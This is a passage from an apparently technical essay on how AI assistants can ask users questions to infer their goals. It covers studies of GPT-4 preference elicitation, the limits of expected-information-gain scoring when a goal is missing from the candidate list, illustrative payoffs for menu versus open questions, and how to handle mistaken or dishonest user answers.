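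*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 could predict people's decisions on new cases after five minutes of learning about their preferences, such as which articles they would read. Some of the 388 participants answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, some answered open questions, and some judged examples it made up. The rest wrote instructions or labeled existing examples. The answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the instructions or labels, and participants reported less effort. The questions also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of. Because the time was fixed, the study measured the accuracy of the predictions, not the number of questions saved.

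In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-4 with an explicit calculation of information gain in a system called OPEN, which they tested on about 40 people per method. GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A particle filter tracks how much the reader seems to care about each feature. The system then picks the most informative comparison between two kinds of article, each described by two features, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with examples.

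After five minutes of questions, participants chose between real articles in 15 pairs. When the same Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. People did much worse when they saw the features as a coded list instead of an ordinary question, so the wording mattered as well as the choice of question. This study also fixed the time for questions and did not report how many questions OPEN saved.

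Newer models seem to ask better questions. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gain of yes-or-no questions in games. Larger models gained more information per question and finished in fewer steps, especially when they reasoned step by step. Smaller models partly made up the difference by considering more questions per turn.

People also seem to recognize an informative question. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), an annotator saw the remaining candidates and two possible questions, and picked the question they thought would narrow the candidates better. They picked the one with higher expected information gain in 153 of 200 pairs. This supports using expected information gain when the candidates can be listed, although one person made all the choices and didn't have to answer the questions.

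If a builder asks a model how useful a piece of information would be instead of calculating it, the score depends heavily on the model. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) reports that different models scored the same argument about multi-party systems from 0.38 to 1.00 for the same objective, and warns against treating these scores as comparable measurements of information value.

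### Goals that a computed question can't reveal

Expected information gain depends only on the candidate goals in the posterior. A goal missing from the candidates has zero probability, so it does not affect which question the recognizer picks.

Suppose the office user is looking for a duplicate payment, which isn't on the list, and has just sorted the invoices by amount. The best question would be "Are you checking whether you paid a bill twice?" Its expected gain would be 0.92 bits with the full list of four goals, but it is zero with the short list, because the answer would be "no" under every listed goal. The assistant therefore never asks it.

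A question about the listed goals can even make the error worse. If the assistant asks, "Is this about one supplier's bill?", a user looking for a duplicate payment will truthfully say yes. The assistant then becomes certain that the user is in a dispute. OPEN has a similar limit, because it can't ask about a feature that GPT-4 left out of the original ten. Handa and colleagues suggest expanding the feature space during the conversation.

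The builder can add "something else" to a list of options, but shouldn't use the calculation of expected information to decide whether to include it. As with the "none of these" hypothesis, the probability assigned to an unlisted goal can fall to 0.01 even when the user has one, and the option then seems to add less than 0.1 bits of information.

An open question such as "What are you trying to do?" lets the user name any goal, but it takes more effort to answer, and the assistant has to interpret the reply. It is also harder to score in advance, since there may be infinitely many answers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest estimating its expected gain from sampled answers. But if a language model writes those answers by imagining users with the listed goals, the estimate will again leave out goals that aren't on the list.

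The table compares these forms of question, using made-up point values. Reading and answering a menu subtracts 1 point, answering an open question subtracts 3, and getting the right help adds 10. The assistant asks an open question whenever someone chooses "something else", and it always understands the reply.

| Form of question | Average benefit if 5% of users have a missing goal | If 37% do |
|---|---|---|
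| Menu of the listed goals | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Menu with "something else", if everyone with a missing goal chooses it | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| The same menu, if only half of them choose it | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Open question | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When missing goals are rare, the menu with "something else" is best, since most users never have to type anything. When the user's goal is missing 37 percent of the time, the open question is better if half the users with a missing goal pick the nearest listed option instead of "something else". They may well do so, because people tend to accept an explanation that someone offers them. A builder can measure how often this happens by asking a sample of users the open question after they have used the menu.

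Some evidence suggests that open questions are worth the effort. In Handa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 made far better predictions after asking open questions than after asking for comparisons. The full OPEN system still did better, but it can't use open questions. Some participants also complained that GPT-4 repeated its questions or ignored parts of their answers, so open questions help only if the assistant uses the answers.

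### Unreliable answers

Users misread questions, click the wrong button and sometimes don't know what they want. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' method gives each answer a likelihood of zero or one under each candidate, so one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the correct candidate. Mirsky and colleagues' rules have the same weakness.

The recognizer can instead treat an answer as one more observation. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong. If a user in a dispute mistakenly says this isn't about one supplier's bill, the probability of a dispute falls from 0.72 to 0.22. Later actions can raise it again.

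Errors also make questions less valuable. With the same error rate, the expected gain from the question about one supplier falls from 0.86 bits to 0.44. The value of asking about the tax return falls from 1.3 points to about 0.3, which is less than the one point lost by interrupting.

Asking again helps if the user's mouse slipped, but not if they misunderstood the question, because they will probably misunderstand it again. Some questions are also hard for anyone to answer accurately. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted poorly which articles they chose. Weights inferred from their answers to the comparisons did better. This favors having the office assistant ask at the lowest level that settles which help to give, with a question about a concrete next step such as "Shall I open your emails with this supplier?"

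Users may also have a reason to lie. Someone who is altering invoices to hide a theft will probably say they are working on the tax return. If 90 percent of thieves and everyone who really is working on the tax return would give this answer, it lowers the odds of theft relative to the tax return by only a tenth. An assistant that assumed honest answers would rule out theft.
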